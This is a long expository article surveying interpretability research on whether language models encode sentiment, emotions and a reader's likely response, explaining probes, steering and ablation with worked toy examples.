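# Whether language models represent how a reader will understand and feel a sentence

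## What would it mean for a model to represent a reader's response?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. To get those probabilities, it first computes many intermediate numbers. Interpretability research studies what information those numbers carry. Researchers have looked in them for grammar, facts, and whether a text is cheerful or angry. A harder question is whether they also carry information about what a reader will understand and feel when reading a sentence, and what the reader will think of the writer.

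People ask chatbots whether an email will come across as rude. A good answer might rest on a representation of how the recipient will respond, or the model might put it together from what people have written about rude emails.

### One sentence, six properties

Suppose Maya comes home to a kitchen full of smoke and messages her flatmate Tom, "You've outdone yourself this time." Tom pastes it into a chatbot and asks what to write back. The chatbot's internal numbers could carry information about at least six things.

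| Property | In this case |
|---|---|
| Literal content | Tom has surpassed his own earlier efforts |
| The writer's feeling | Maya feels annoyed, or amused |
| The speaker's intention | Maya wants to scold Tom, or to tease him |
| What the reader infers | Tom works out that the praise is sarcastic, or takes it as praise |
| What the reader feels | Tom feels hurt, or laughs |
| The tone of the model's own reply | The chatbot is about to produce something soothing |

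Any of these can vary without the others changing. Maya may be fond of Tom and only teasing. Tom may recognise the sarcasm and not mind it, or he may have forgotten the pan on the stove, mistake the rebuke for praise and feel proud. The chatbot's reply may be cheerful whatever Tom feels. The writer and speaker can also be different people, since a novelist who gives the line to a character need not share the character's irritation. A friend who reads the message over Tom's shoulder is also a reader, and may wince at it even if Tom laughs.

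In ordinary text, though, the six properties tend to occur together. Angry people choose harsh words, mean to hurt, and often succeed. Suppose a researcher collects a thousand messages, asks annotators to mark the hurtful ones, and finds a pattern in the model's numbers that matches the marks. The pattern could reflect the readers' hurt, but it could just as well reflect harsh vocabulary, the writers' anger, or the apologetic reply the model is about to produce. More messages of the same sort would not show which. The researcher needs texts that have some of these properties without the others, such as friendly insults and polite cruelty.

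### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; "outdone" might become "out" and "done". It replaces each token with a list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises these lists one layer after another. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a standard transformer each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the list for "time" can take up something from "outdone". A small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms each token's list separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there:

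h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (attention output) + (MLP output)

Here h_ℓ is the activation, the list of numbers for one token after layer ℓ. The running sum is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to.

In a model that predicts the next word, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The activation at "You" therefore cannot reflect anything later in the message, but the activation at "time" can draw on the whole sentence and any earlier mention of smoke, so many researchers use the activation at the last token. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared this choice with averaging over all tokens in two large models, and the last token gave steadier results.

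A list of numbers is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, usually thousands. Much of the research assumes that a property corresponds to a direction in this space, so that texts with more of the property lie further along it. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

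### Finding a direction

The simplest way to find a direction is the difference of means. One gathers texts with the property and texts without it, runs both sets through the model, averages the activations in each set, and subtracts:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

Take a toy model whose activations have only two numbers. Let the average for messages that pleased their readers be μ₊ = (3, 1), and the average for messages that did not be μ₋ = (1, 2). Then w = (2, −1). A new message produces the activation (2.5, 1). To score it, measure its position from the midpoint between the two averages, (2, 1.5), and take the inner product with w:

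(2.5 − 2) × 2 + (1 − 1.5) × (−1) = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5

The score is above zero, so the message counts as positive. Geometrically, its activation lies closer to (3, 1) than to (1, 2).

A linear probe has the same form, but its weights are learned. Training adjusts w and an offset b until w·h + b separates the labelled examples with as little error as possible. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the uses of such probes in language research and their shortcomings. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma models. The difference of means averaged 0.942 and the trained probe 0.940, so training did not help there. It did help on rhetorical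 questions from Twitter, where Yao and colleagues got close to 0.9 with trained probes and about 0.8 with the difference of means.

Both methods need labels, so the researcher must decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation h as a sum of directions from a very long list, with only a few active at once. In symbols, h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the directions, or features, and z holds their strengths, most of them zero. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total strength of the features. A person or, often, another language model must then name each feature by examining the texts that activate it.

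That naming step is a weak point. Detection scores averaged 0.695 when Wu and colleagues used the existing names to pick a feature for each concept, and 0.917 when they picked the feature that best fitted their labelled examples.

### Changing the activations

Steering adds a multiple of a direction w to the activations while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αw. In the toy model, the activation (1.5, 2) scores −1.5. With α = 0.5, it becomes (2.5, 1.5), which scores 1. The remaining layers process the altered activation, and the researcher examines the output. If w concerned pleased readers, the chatbot might now treat Maya's message as a compliment.

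Ablation takes something away. To remove a direction, one subtracts from each activation the part that lies along it:

h − (h·w / w·w) w

For h = (2.5, 1), the inner product h·w is 4 and w·w is 5, so the calculation subtracts 0.8w and leaves (0.9, 1.8). The same calculation moves both class averages to (1, 2), so the classes can no longer be separated along w. If the model had been relying on that direction, it should now do worse at something it did well before. Researchers run similar tests by ablating single autoencoder features and whole components.

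### Four tests

The claim that a model encodes how a reader will feel can mean four things, and they make increasing demands on the evidence.

1. Decoding: a probe recovers the property from the activations of texts it was not trained on.
2. New wordings: the probe still works when vocabulary and subject change, on texts where a classifier that merely counts words fails.
3. Intervention: changing the activations along the direction changes the output in the expected way.
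4. Ordinary use: the model relies on the property when nobody is interfering with it.

Other fields make similar distinctions. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the meanings of "representation" in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into three groups: a state may carry information, carry it in a usable form, or actually be used by the system. In the loosest sense, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The retina's output carries information about the identity of the object in view, but that information needs much more processing before anything can act on it. The paper does not treat the stricter senses as more correct, because different senses serve different projects. A claim about how a model arrives at its answers requires the strictest sense, in which the model actually uses the state.

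Decoding alone shows little, because a text's wording can be enough to predict the label. Wu and colleagues also trained a classifier on word counts alone, and it scored 0.914, within three points of the best methods that read activations. They had generated their texts with a language model, and such texts have verbal habits that a word-count classifier can exploit. A probe that scores 0.94 in that setting may be detecting little more than vocabulary. Maya's sentence could provide a better check, because the same five words can follow a triumph or a fire. If the rest of the text is neutrally worded, word counts provide almost no information about which one occurred.

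A probe can also score well by learning the labels itself, even when the model doesn't represent the reader's response. A flexible enough classifier can fit labels that have no connection with the text, so Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 that researchers train a second probe on random labels and report the gap in accuracy. Barez and colleagues list this among the standards for probing, along with keeping probes simple.

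A direction that detects a property well may still be poor at steering the model's output. In AXBENCH's steering tests, another language model graded the steered outputs from 0 to 2 for whether they contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The trained probe's direction scored 0.098 and the difference of means scored 0.239, although the two had detected concepts equally well. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

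The clearest example of a gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses comes from BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues found that a linear probe could tell from BERT's activations whether a word began a phrase, with 85% accuracy against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. When they removed every direction from which a linear probe could read this property, BERT's accuracy at predicting words stayed at 94%. Removing detailed part-of-speech information cut it to 12%.

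That second number needs to be compared with a control that removes random directions. Part-of-speech information took up 585 directions, and removing as many random ones lowered accuracy to 56%, so only the drop beyond that concerns grammar. For the grammatical relations between words, accuracy fell to 12% with random removal and 7% with targeted removal, so the evidence that the model uses them is much weaker than the raw drop suggests. Elazar and colleagues also gave the removed labels back to the model, which restored accuracy to 93% for parts of speech. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) keeps the same sequence of checks but uses methods meant to remove less unrelated information.

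A small recent experiment found the same gap in a newer model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) split the direction of a probe for truth and falsehood in Gemma-2-9B into autoencoder features. When the researchers removed features that the probe weighted heavily but that the model's answer was not especially sensitive to, 6% of the True/False answers flipped. Removing features that ranked high on both measures flipped up to 27%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Some of that difference was due to the selection method, because the researchers had picked the features that ranked high on both measures partly for their influence on the answer. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the difference shrank to 12% against 8.5%.

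A successful intervention does not by itself prove that a model ordinarily uses the representation being altered. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes hidden pathways, parts of a network that stay inactive on natural input in a given context and switch on only when someone alters the activations. Steering could therefore produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports a test that planted such pathways deliberately. On one task, 81–100% of the successful interventions found by an optimised search worked mainly through the planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed this kind of reliance on unusual activity. This result is reassuring, but it covers only small, older models and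 the one kind of unusual activity that the method detects.

A failed test is also hard to interpret. If removing a direction changes nothing, the model may hold the same information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out. The four tests also don't form a strict hierarchy. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found that swapping certain activations in the middle layers changed the count, even though probes could read little about the count from them.

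### Why interpretable asks for more than decodable

Calling a direction interpretable means claiming to know what it represents, and a probe's accuracy is not enough to establish that, because several different directions can separate the same two classes. Yao and colleagues trained probes to tell rhetorical questions from real ones on Twitter posts and on Reddit comments. Each probe worked fairly well on the other's data, with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.8. Yet when both ranked the same texts, the overlap between their top fifths was often below 0.2. In one model, the Reddit probe gave high scores to long arguments built around a question, while the Twitter probe gave them to short quips. One of the three Reddit texts that the Twitter probe ranked highest had been labelled non-rhetorical by a human.

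*Beyond Decodability* (2026) argues that a high decoding score shows that information is available in an activation, but not how much it shapes the activation. A probe trained to detect a reader's hurt could therefore score highly by picking up a faint trace of that hurt. It could also score highly by picking up a strong signal of the writer's anger, if the two are correlated in the training data.

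Harding's 2023 proposal from philosophy goes further, requiring that a representation carry information, that the system use that information, and that the representation be able to be wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts similar versions of the first two conditions but drops the third, arguing that misrepresentation by itself explains nothing. The third condition is still useful to look for when studying readers' responses. If an activation marked Tom as pleased, and the chatbot congratulated him because of it when he was hurt, that mistake would be good evidence that the activation represented Tom's reaction.

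### The argument from prediction

A base model, which has learned only to predict text, might encode readers' feelings even though its training text doesn't label them. After Maya's message, the next line of the chat might be "sorry, I'll scrub the pan" or "thank you!!", and which is likelier depends on what Maya meant and how Tom took it. Novels, reviews and forum threads are full of similar exchanges. A network that computed something like intention and reaction would better predict what comes next, and training reinforces whatever improves prediction. Grammar is a partial precedent, since BERT was trained without part-of-speech labels but its word predictions still turned out to depend on parts of speech.

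The argument shows that encoding a reader's response could help a model, but not that training led it to do so. The model might do nearly as well with simpler cues, such as exclamation marks or an earlier mention of smoke. It might also encode Maya's mood and predict the likely reply directly from that, with no intermediate representation of Tom.

Text also leaves out some reactions. It preserves what people wrote back, but someone who feels hurt and stays silent leaves no tokens to predict. When a story reports a reaction, it is usually a character's, not the reader's. Further training on human ratings, which turns many base models into chatbots, more directly favors encoding what pleases a reader. But the reader in that case is the rater, and the text is the model's own answer.

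## How do models encode whether a text is positive or negative?

In language research, the sentiment of a text is the favourable or unfavourable attitude it expresses. Sentiment is simpler than a reader's response, and researchers have studied it for longer, partly because millions of online reviews already include the writer's star rating. It is therefore a good test of how much a direction in a model's activations can explain.

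### A sentiment unit in a network trained on reviews

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The reviews were not labelled as favourable or unfavourable. The network processed text one byte (roughly one character) at a time, updated a list of 4,096 numbers at each step, and used the list to predict the next byte.

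When the researchers trained linear probes on these numbers, or units, they noticed that one unit closely tracked sentiment. A threshold on that unit alone correctly classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews. Using a probe on all 4,096 units raised accuracy only to 92.88%.

The researchers also fixed the unit's value at 1 or −1 while the network generated new reviews. At 1, the reviews praised hammocks and fitted trousers. At −1, they complained about broken products and wasted money, although one complaint included the phrase "Great little item".

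The network did less well on Yelp reviews of businesses. A probe on the full list reached 95.22% accuracy, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used only the frequencies of words and short phrases. Radford and colleagues suggested that this was partly because the network was trained on Amazon product reviews, which rarely mention things that matter in restaurant reviews, such as hospitality and atmosphere.

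### One direction in several models

No single entry in a transformer's residual stream has special status, so later researchers looked for directions instead of units. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 small and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They began with templated reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", in which the adjective and verb were either both positive or both negative.

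Five methods each computed a direction from the activations at the adjective. One took the difference between the mean activations for positive and negative adjectives, and another trained a linear probe. Two methods used no labels. One of these sorted the activations into two clusters and joined their centres, and the other took the line along which the activations varied most. The fifth method, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a direction so that changing activations along it changes the model's answer as much as possible. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity between any two of the five directions was between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means that two directions are identical. It was at most 0.02 between a random direction and any of the five.

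The direction responds to more than individual words. Tigges and colleagues followed the negated word in 27 examples of negation, such as "You never fail", through the layers of GPT-2 small. "Fail" starts on the negative side and ends up on the positive side. Using the direction found by clustering, they saw the negated word switch sides between the first and tenth layers in 96% of the examples.

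To test whether the direction affects the output, the researchers used directional patching. They ran the model on one text, took its activation h* at some layer, and used it to alter the activation h of a second text with the opposite sentiment:

h′ = h + ((h* − h)·w / w·w) w

This moves the second text to the first one's position along w and changes nothing else. In the toy model with w = (2, −1), suppose the second text has h = (2.5, 1) and the first has h* = (1.5, 2). Their inner products with w are 4 and 1, and w·w is 5, so the calculation subtracts (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6 times w from h, which gives h′ = (1.3, 1.6).

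Patching along the DAS direction in Pythia-1.4b reversed the model's classification of every templated review. It also reversed 53.5% of classifications, against 0.6% for a random direction, on 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of human-labeled sentences from film reviews. The difference-of-means direction reversed 82% on the templates but only 17% on SST. Some of DAS's advantage is expected, because its training rewards changes in the output. Tigges and colleagues warned that DAS may overfit or push activations outside their normal range.

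Ablation gives better evidence that the model relies on the direction when nobody is steering it. The researchers used SST reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the DAS direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy to 62%, while removing random directions changed it by less than one point. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 points of its 50-point advantage over chance.

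### Sentiment at the commas

The same researchers also traced where in a text the model stores this information. They gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which Carl hates parties, Jack loves them, both are invited to a gala, and the last sentence begins "Jack feels very". They measured how strongly the model preferred "excited" to "nervous" as the next word. To answer well, the model has to track which man likes parties.

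Several of the model's attention heads, the units of its attention, drew mainly on the comma after "parties" and less on the words that state the preference. To see how much the commas mattered, Tigges and colleagues replaced the information at the commas with information from a story with the preferences reversed. They held the attention patterns fixed so that the model could not compensate by drawing on other tokens.

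| What they replaced | Change in the model's preference |
|---|---|
| The whole phrase, commas included | −75% |
| The words before the comma only | −38% |
| The commas only | −37% |

The commas mattered as much as the words, though commas have no sentiment of their own. Punctuation mattered more when there was more text between it and the end of the story. In a version with full stops, they had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases before them. When 22 tokens of irrelevant text were added after them, they had 1.15 times the effect.

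The pattern also appears in real reviews. Removing the sentiment direction only at the commas lowered Pythia-2.8b's accuracy on SST by 18 points, nearly half of the 38-point drop from removing it everywhere. The model evidently stores a clause's sentiment at a token such as a comma and uses it later.

A researcher who examines only the emotional words or only the last token could miss this. Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) probed Llama models in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* and found that the last token was not consistently the most informative about sentiment. Their probes distinguished positive from negative best in the middle layers. Patching also transferred best from the templates to SST in layers near the middle, where a model has combined words but not yet determined its output.

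### What a shared direction leaves out

The 2023 templates varied little besides polarity, but a model might encode a complaint differently depending on its tone and audience. To test this, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, built a dataset by having GPT-4o write about 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time. Each event had a good and a bad outcome, and GPT-4o wrote eight versions of each outcome, one for each of four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic, restrained) and four audiences (specialists, the general public, children, peers). This produced 221 × 2 × 8 = 3,536 texts.

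The texts were run through a Llama, a Mistral and a Gemma model, each with seven or eight billion parameters. The shared sentiment direction is the activation for the good version of a text minus that for the bad version, averaged over the training events and over every tone and audience. It generalized well to new events, where the average difference for the tones or for the audiences had a cosine similarity of 0.953 to 0.975 with it. For a single pair of texts, however, the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference.

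These figures are consistent, because averaging mostly cancels the differences specific to each pair. Suppose every difference has a shared part of length 1 and an individual part of length 2, and the individual parts point in unrelated directions. The shared part then accounts for 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the squared length. The test set has 33 events, and averaging over that many pairs shrinks the individual parts to a combined length of about 2/√33 = 0.35. The average then has a cosine of 1/√(1 + 0.35²), or about 0.94, with the shared direction. A large remainder could therefore consist entirely of the details of each event, so its size alone is not evidence against a single sentiment direction.

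The better evidence is that the remainder depends on tone and audience. Du and colleagues predicted the tone of each remainder by finding the tone with the nearest average, and did the same for audience. Their accuracy exceeded the 95th percentile of results with shuffled labels by 11 to 36 percentage points for tone and 5 to 33 for audience. They also found the pattern when they estimated it separately from different events. It is less clear what the pattern consists of. Some of it may come from vocabulary, since different registers have different words for disapproval. In the formal complaint about the restaurant, the change "was inadequately communicated", while the casual one contains the phrase "a confusing message".

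Two further experiments give only limited evidence about sentiment. In one, the researchers erased the directions linked to tone or audience, which left 46% to 64% of the measured structure, while erasing random directions left practically all of it. Because they erased the directions from recorded differences and not from a running model, the test locates the information but doesn't show that the model uses it. In the other, they steered Llama towards a different tone as it wrote. A GPT-4o judge found the steered sentence closer to the target tone in 92.8% of 608 comparisons, and 150 of 152 steered sentences kept the good or bad outcome. This shows that tone can change while polarity stays the same. But the steering direction was an average over good and bad versions, which cancels the part of tone that depends on polarity, so the experiment doesn't test whether the tone-dependent part of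 sentiment affects anything.

### Good news and bad news

In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) questions whether models handle praise and complaint in the same way, as a single direction running from one to the other would suggest. The evidence comes from three small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B and the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Each of the 100 neutral prompts had a good and a bad counterpart. In one set, the writer has received an email about a dream PhD program, has just been accepted into it, or has just been rejected from it.

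Venkatesh scored the model's next word by comparing the probabilities of words like "congratulations" and "thrilled" with those of words like "okay", "noted" and "sorry". Venkatesh then replaced the neutral prompt's activations with those from the good-news or bad-news prompt, one layer at a time, to find where this had the largest effect. The effect peaked at 53–66% of the model's depth for good news and at 14–27% for bad news.

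That could mean that models process bad news by a separate and faster route. Venkatesh also offers the simpler explanation that words such as "rejected" and "failed" are easy to recognise, while good news may need more context. The design included a check that held the topic constant, and the score rose for the good version and fell for the bad one in 69%, 80% and 85% of cases in the three models. This rules out a model that responds only to the mention of a PhD, but it doesn't decide between the two explanations, because a model that recognises the word "rejected" would also pass.

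A better test would use bad news that contains no emotionally negative words. GPT-2 small takes several layers to reverse the sentiment of a negated word, so if vocabulary explains the early peak, a message like "My contract was not renewed" should produce a later one. The career prompts, which Venkatesh describes as more formal and hedged, showed the weakest difference between good and bad news, and in the larger Qwen model the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). This is only weak evidence for the vocabulary explanation.

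A low score often means only that the model is unlikely to offer congratulations, because "okay", "noted" and "received" are neutral words. The scores also measure the reply the model is preparing, and the model may encode that the news is good at a different depth from the one at which it prepares to congratulate someone.

Steering also worked more consistently with the good-news direction than with the bad-news direction. Adding the good-news direction to 50 neutral prompts raised the score for 92% to 100% of them, and subtracting it lowered the score for 70% to 84%. The bad-news direction had a strong but reversed effect in Llama and little effect in the Qwen models.

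### What a probe can read and what the model uses

A probe can recover sentiment even from directions that researchers found without using sentiment labels. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) extracted eight emotion vectors, which are directions for emotions such as joy and anger, from two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. A probe that used only a text's positions along these eight directions correctly classified 88.7% of tweets from the TweetEval collection in the smaller model and 90.7% in the larger. Probes on the full activations were only about three percentage points more accurate, while probes on random directions were 53–54% accurate.

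Next they removed the seven-dimensional space spanned by the emotion vectors while the models classified tweets. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points in one model and 9.7 in the other. Removing seven random dimensions reduced it by less than one point, but that comparison is unfair because activations have far more of their length in the emotion space than in a random one. The researchers therefore weakened the emotion removal until it changed the activations as much as the random removal did. It then lowered accuracy by 2.4 points more than the random removal in the smaller model and 1.1 points more in the larger. On SST-2, the version of SST with only positive and negative labels, the extra losses were 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

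The matched figures are small partly because the matched removal was weak. It took out only about two fifths of the emotion component in the smaller model and one fifth in the larger, based on the average sizes that Khan and colleagues report, and the size of the change grows with the square of the fraction removed. The full removal overstates how special the emotion space is, and the matched removal doesn't show how much the model would lose without that space.

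The researchers formed a general pleasant–unpleasant direction from the emotion vectors and used it to steer the models. In its raw form, this direction shifted the models' sentiment judgements less than the most effective of 50 random directions did. After the researchers removed a pattern common to neutral texts, the direction shifted the judgements more than any of the 50. A direction computed directly from sentiment labels had the largest effect throughout.

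The smaller model's activations also contained evidence about sentiment that its answers did not reflect. Its answers on the tweets were 85.9% correct, while a classifier that combined its output with the eight emotion scores reached 92.1%. When the researchers applied the same classifiers to 20,000 Amazon reviews without retraining, the combined classifier beat one that used the output alone by half a point in the smaller model and did slightly worse in the larger model. Much of what the classifier had learned was apparently specific to tweets.

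### One direction or a subspace?

The claim that models encode sentiment along a single direction explains several findings. Five methods find nearly the same direction, and a direction found using templated reviews also affects how a model classifies real ones. Removing it eliminates most of the model's ability to classify real reviews. In newer and larger models, the average difference between representations of good and bad outcomes still points the same way for new events.

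A single sentiment direction doesn't fully explain how models encode sentiment, even in the experiments that support the idea. GPT-2 small handles the templated reviews with a circuit of nine attention heads. When Tigges and colleagues patched this circuit at the adjective and verb, patching along the sentiment direction alone reversed 58% of the verdicts, while patching along all directions reversed 97%. They suspected that the direction might be a blend of several more specific ones. In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) scored texts by their position along a sentiment vector. They found that the method carries over to new material, but that a straight line is only an approximation.

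Representing sentiment with a subspace, meaning several directions instead of one, doesn't always help. When Tigges and colleagues let DAS use two or three dimensions instead of one, results improved on data like the training data but got worse elsewhere. On SST, the share of reversed verdicts fell from 53.5% with one dimension to 49.0% with two and 39.4% with three. The added dimensions had probably fitted quirks of the templates. The dimensions that Du and colleagues found do recur across events, most likely because their texts deliberately vary tone and audience. Nobody has yet patched those dimensions in a running model to see whether they change its verdict on a text.

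Some of the disagreement is only about description. We can describe a model as having separate directions for positive and negative, p and n. We can also describe it as having a direction x for whether a word is emotionally charged and a direction y for whether that charge is positive or negative, with p = x + y and n = x − y. Tigges and colleagues point out that both descriptions define the same plane. If the early peak for bad news turned out not to depend on vocabulary, it would be a reason to prefer separate directions.

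A single direction is a good enough approximation for predicting whether a model will classify a review as positive or negative. A subspace with more dimensions better describes how the model encodes formal and casual complaints differently, but there is still only weak evidence that the model uses the extra dimensions.

### Whose sentiment do the labels record?

All these studies call their property sentiment or valence, but their labels come from different people and record different things.

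| Texts | Who or what set the label | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews | The reviewer, by giving stars | The writer's overall verdict |
| SST phrases, TweetEval tweets | Annotators | The attitude that a reader finds in the words |
| Templated film reviews | The researchers' word lists | Which words count as positive |
| Texts about 221 events | The outcome given to GPT-4o | Whether things turned out well |
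| Good-news and bad-news prompts | The person who wrote them | Whether the news is good for the writer |

The labels can differ for the same text. A reviewer who gives a film four stars may still write that the ending drags, and an annotator who sees only that sentence will mark it negative. If a formal note says that a restaurant did a poor job of announcing a change, it reports a bad outcome but doesn't necessarily express annoyance. A word list would count Maya's "You've outdone yourself this time" as positive, but an annotator who knew about the smoke would mark it negative.

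The SST annotators come closest to readers in the ordinary sense, but they judged how favourable a phrase was, not how it made them feel. Someone who enjoys a savage film review will still label it negative. A PhD rejection is bad news for the applicant but may be good news for the next person on the waiting list, and none of these datasets has a label for that person's reaction.

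## How do models encode particular emotions, and whose emotions are they?

Anger, fear and sadness are all unpleasant, so a direction that only separates good from bad doesn't distinguish them. Tom would answer Maya differently if she were angry than if the smoke had frightened her. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for separate representations of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat model made by Anthropic, where the researchers work. They also tested whose emotions these representations follow.

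### Making an emotion vector

For each of the 171 emotion words, the researchers had Claude itself write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a rejected scholarship application or a neighbour's plan for a fence. This produced about 205,000 stories. Each had to follow a character who feels the emotion, without using the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so Claude had to convey the feeling through things like behaviour, body language and dialogue.

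The researchers then ran the stories back through Claude and recorded the residual stream. They averaged over every token from the 50th onwards, since the emotion should be clear by then, and over all the stories for an emotion. From this average they subtracted the average for all emotions. If μ_e is the average for emotion e, its vector is

v_e = μ_e − (μ_1 + μ_2 + … + μ_171)/171

This is a difference of means that compares each emotion with the whole set, so whatever all the stories have in common cancels out. The "afraid" vector therefore captures how fear differs from other emotions, and is a poor guide to whether a text is emotional at all.

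Finally, the researchers removed variation unrelated to emotion from the emotion vectors. They recorded activations on dialogues that Claude had written to be emotionless and found the directions along which these activations varied most. They took enough of these directions to account for half of the variation and subtracted each emotion vector's component along them, as in ablation.

A toy model with two numbers and three emotions might have averages of (5, 3) for fear, (1, 2) for joy and (0, 1) for calm. Subtracting the overall average, (2, 2), from the fear average gives a fear vector of (3, 1). If the neutral dialogues vary only in the second number, the last step sets that number to zero, leaving (3, 0). In Claude, this step reduced token-to-token noise, but the main findings held without it. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude.

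The researchers first checked the vectors on a large collection of ordinary documents, and each vector was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. They also wrote twelve messages that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog died that morning. The matching vectors were active just before Claude's reply.

These checks don't rule out that the vectors are responding to stock phrases. In two of the five published sample stories for "nervous", someone wipes their palms on their jeans, so a vector built from such stories could partly detect mentions of sweaty hands. The painkiller experiment described below is a stricter check because it changes only a number in a message.

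The label on each story names a character's emotion. In one story for "desperate", Marcus waits outside Kate's office. She says she doesn't remember him, and he keeps calling to her as security leads him away. Marcus is desperate, Kate is frightened, and a reader might pity him or fear for her. The label refers only to Marcus's emotion, but averaging over the whole story could mix in some of Kate's fear.

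### How the emotions are arranged

Similar emotions have similar vectors. The vectors for fear and anxiety are close together, while those for joy and sadness point in roughly opposite directions. To find the main differences among the 171 vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation. The first component accounts for 26% of the variation and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15% and separates serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones.

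Psychologists often describe emotions by valence, how pleasant they are, and arousal, how intense they are. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in a study of human ratings, the first component of the vectors correlated with valence at r = 0.81 and the second with arousal at r = 0.66. Together, the two components account for only 41% of the variation among the vectors. The researchers weren't surprised by this layout and expected that a much simpler model of word meanings might produce a similar one. The layout shows that the vectors are sensible, but not how Claude uses them.

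In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) found a related layout in Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They used Reddit comments that human raters had sorted into 27 emotions and a neutral class. They asked each model to name the emotion in a comment, kept the activations from its correct answers, and trained a linear probe for each pair of emotions. They placed two emotions further apart on a map when the probe separated them more accurately.

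The maps were V-shaped, with neutral at the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other. Human ratings often have this shape too, because very pleasant and very unpleasant emotions both tend to be intense. Once rotated and rescaled to fit, the maps matched human ratings of emotion words better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32 and 34 of Llama's 80.

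One straight line can't capture a V. Choi and Weber compared their maps with ones made by Isomap, a method that can unroll a bent shape because it measures distance in short hops between neighbouring points. Isomap was clearly better at keeping neighbours together when the maps had one dimension, but the methods barely differed when the maps had two or more. Several straight directions together are therefore a reasonable approximation for emotions.

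They also found that the variation was spread over many dimensions, about 17 for the 20 emotions they could study in Gemma. This partly reflects how they measured distance. Gemma's probes separated emotions with over 90% accuracy on average, which places all the emotions at similar distances from each other. Placing 20 points equally far apart takes 19 dimensions.

The models named the right emotion for only 14% to 21% of the comments, though random guessing among the 28 labels would get under 4%. When a model was wrong, its activations tended to lie between the emotion the raters had chosen and the one the model named. They were slightly closer to the raters' choice in early layers and to the model's answer in late layers. An activation from a late layer may therefore reflect what the model is about to write more than what the comment expresses.

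### Why disgust and surprise are hard to infer

Models recognise some emotions much better than others. Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, tested seven Gemma and Llama models on 9,870 texts labelled with the emotions their writers had reported feeling. They scored the models with F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The average score was between 0.73 and 0.82 for fear, joy and sadness, but only 0.42 for disgust and 0.32 for surprise.

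To find out why, the researchers added the words "the emotion implied is:" after each text and used sparse autoencoders to split the activation at the last token into features. They ablated the features one at a time and kept those that mainly affected the model's score for particular emotion words, which left an average of 251 features per model. Fear depended on a few strong features, and disgust on a larger number of weaker ones.

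The model also did not fully separate disgust from anger. On average, 12% of the features selected for either emotion were selected for both, the largest overlap of any pair. The two sets of features tended to be active on the same texts (r = 0.48). Copying the disgust features from one text into another often changed the model's answer to anger.

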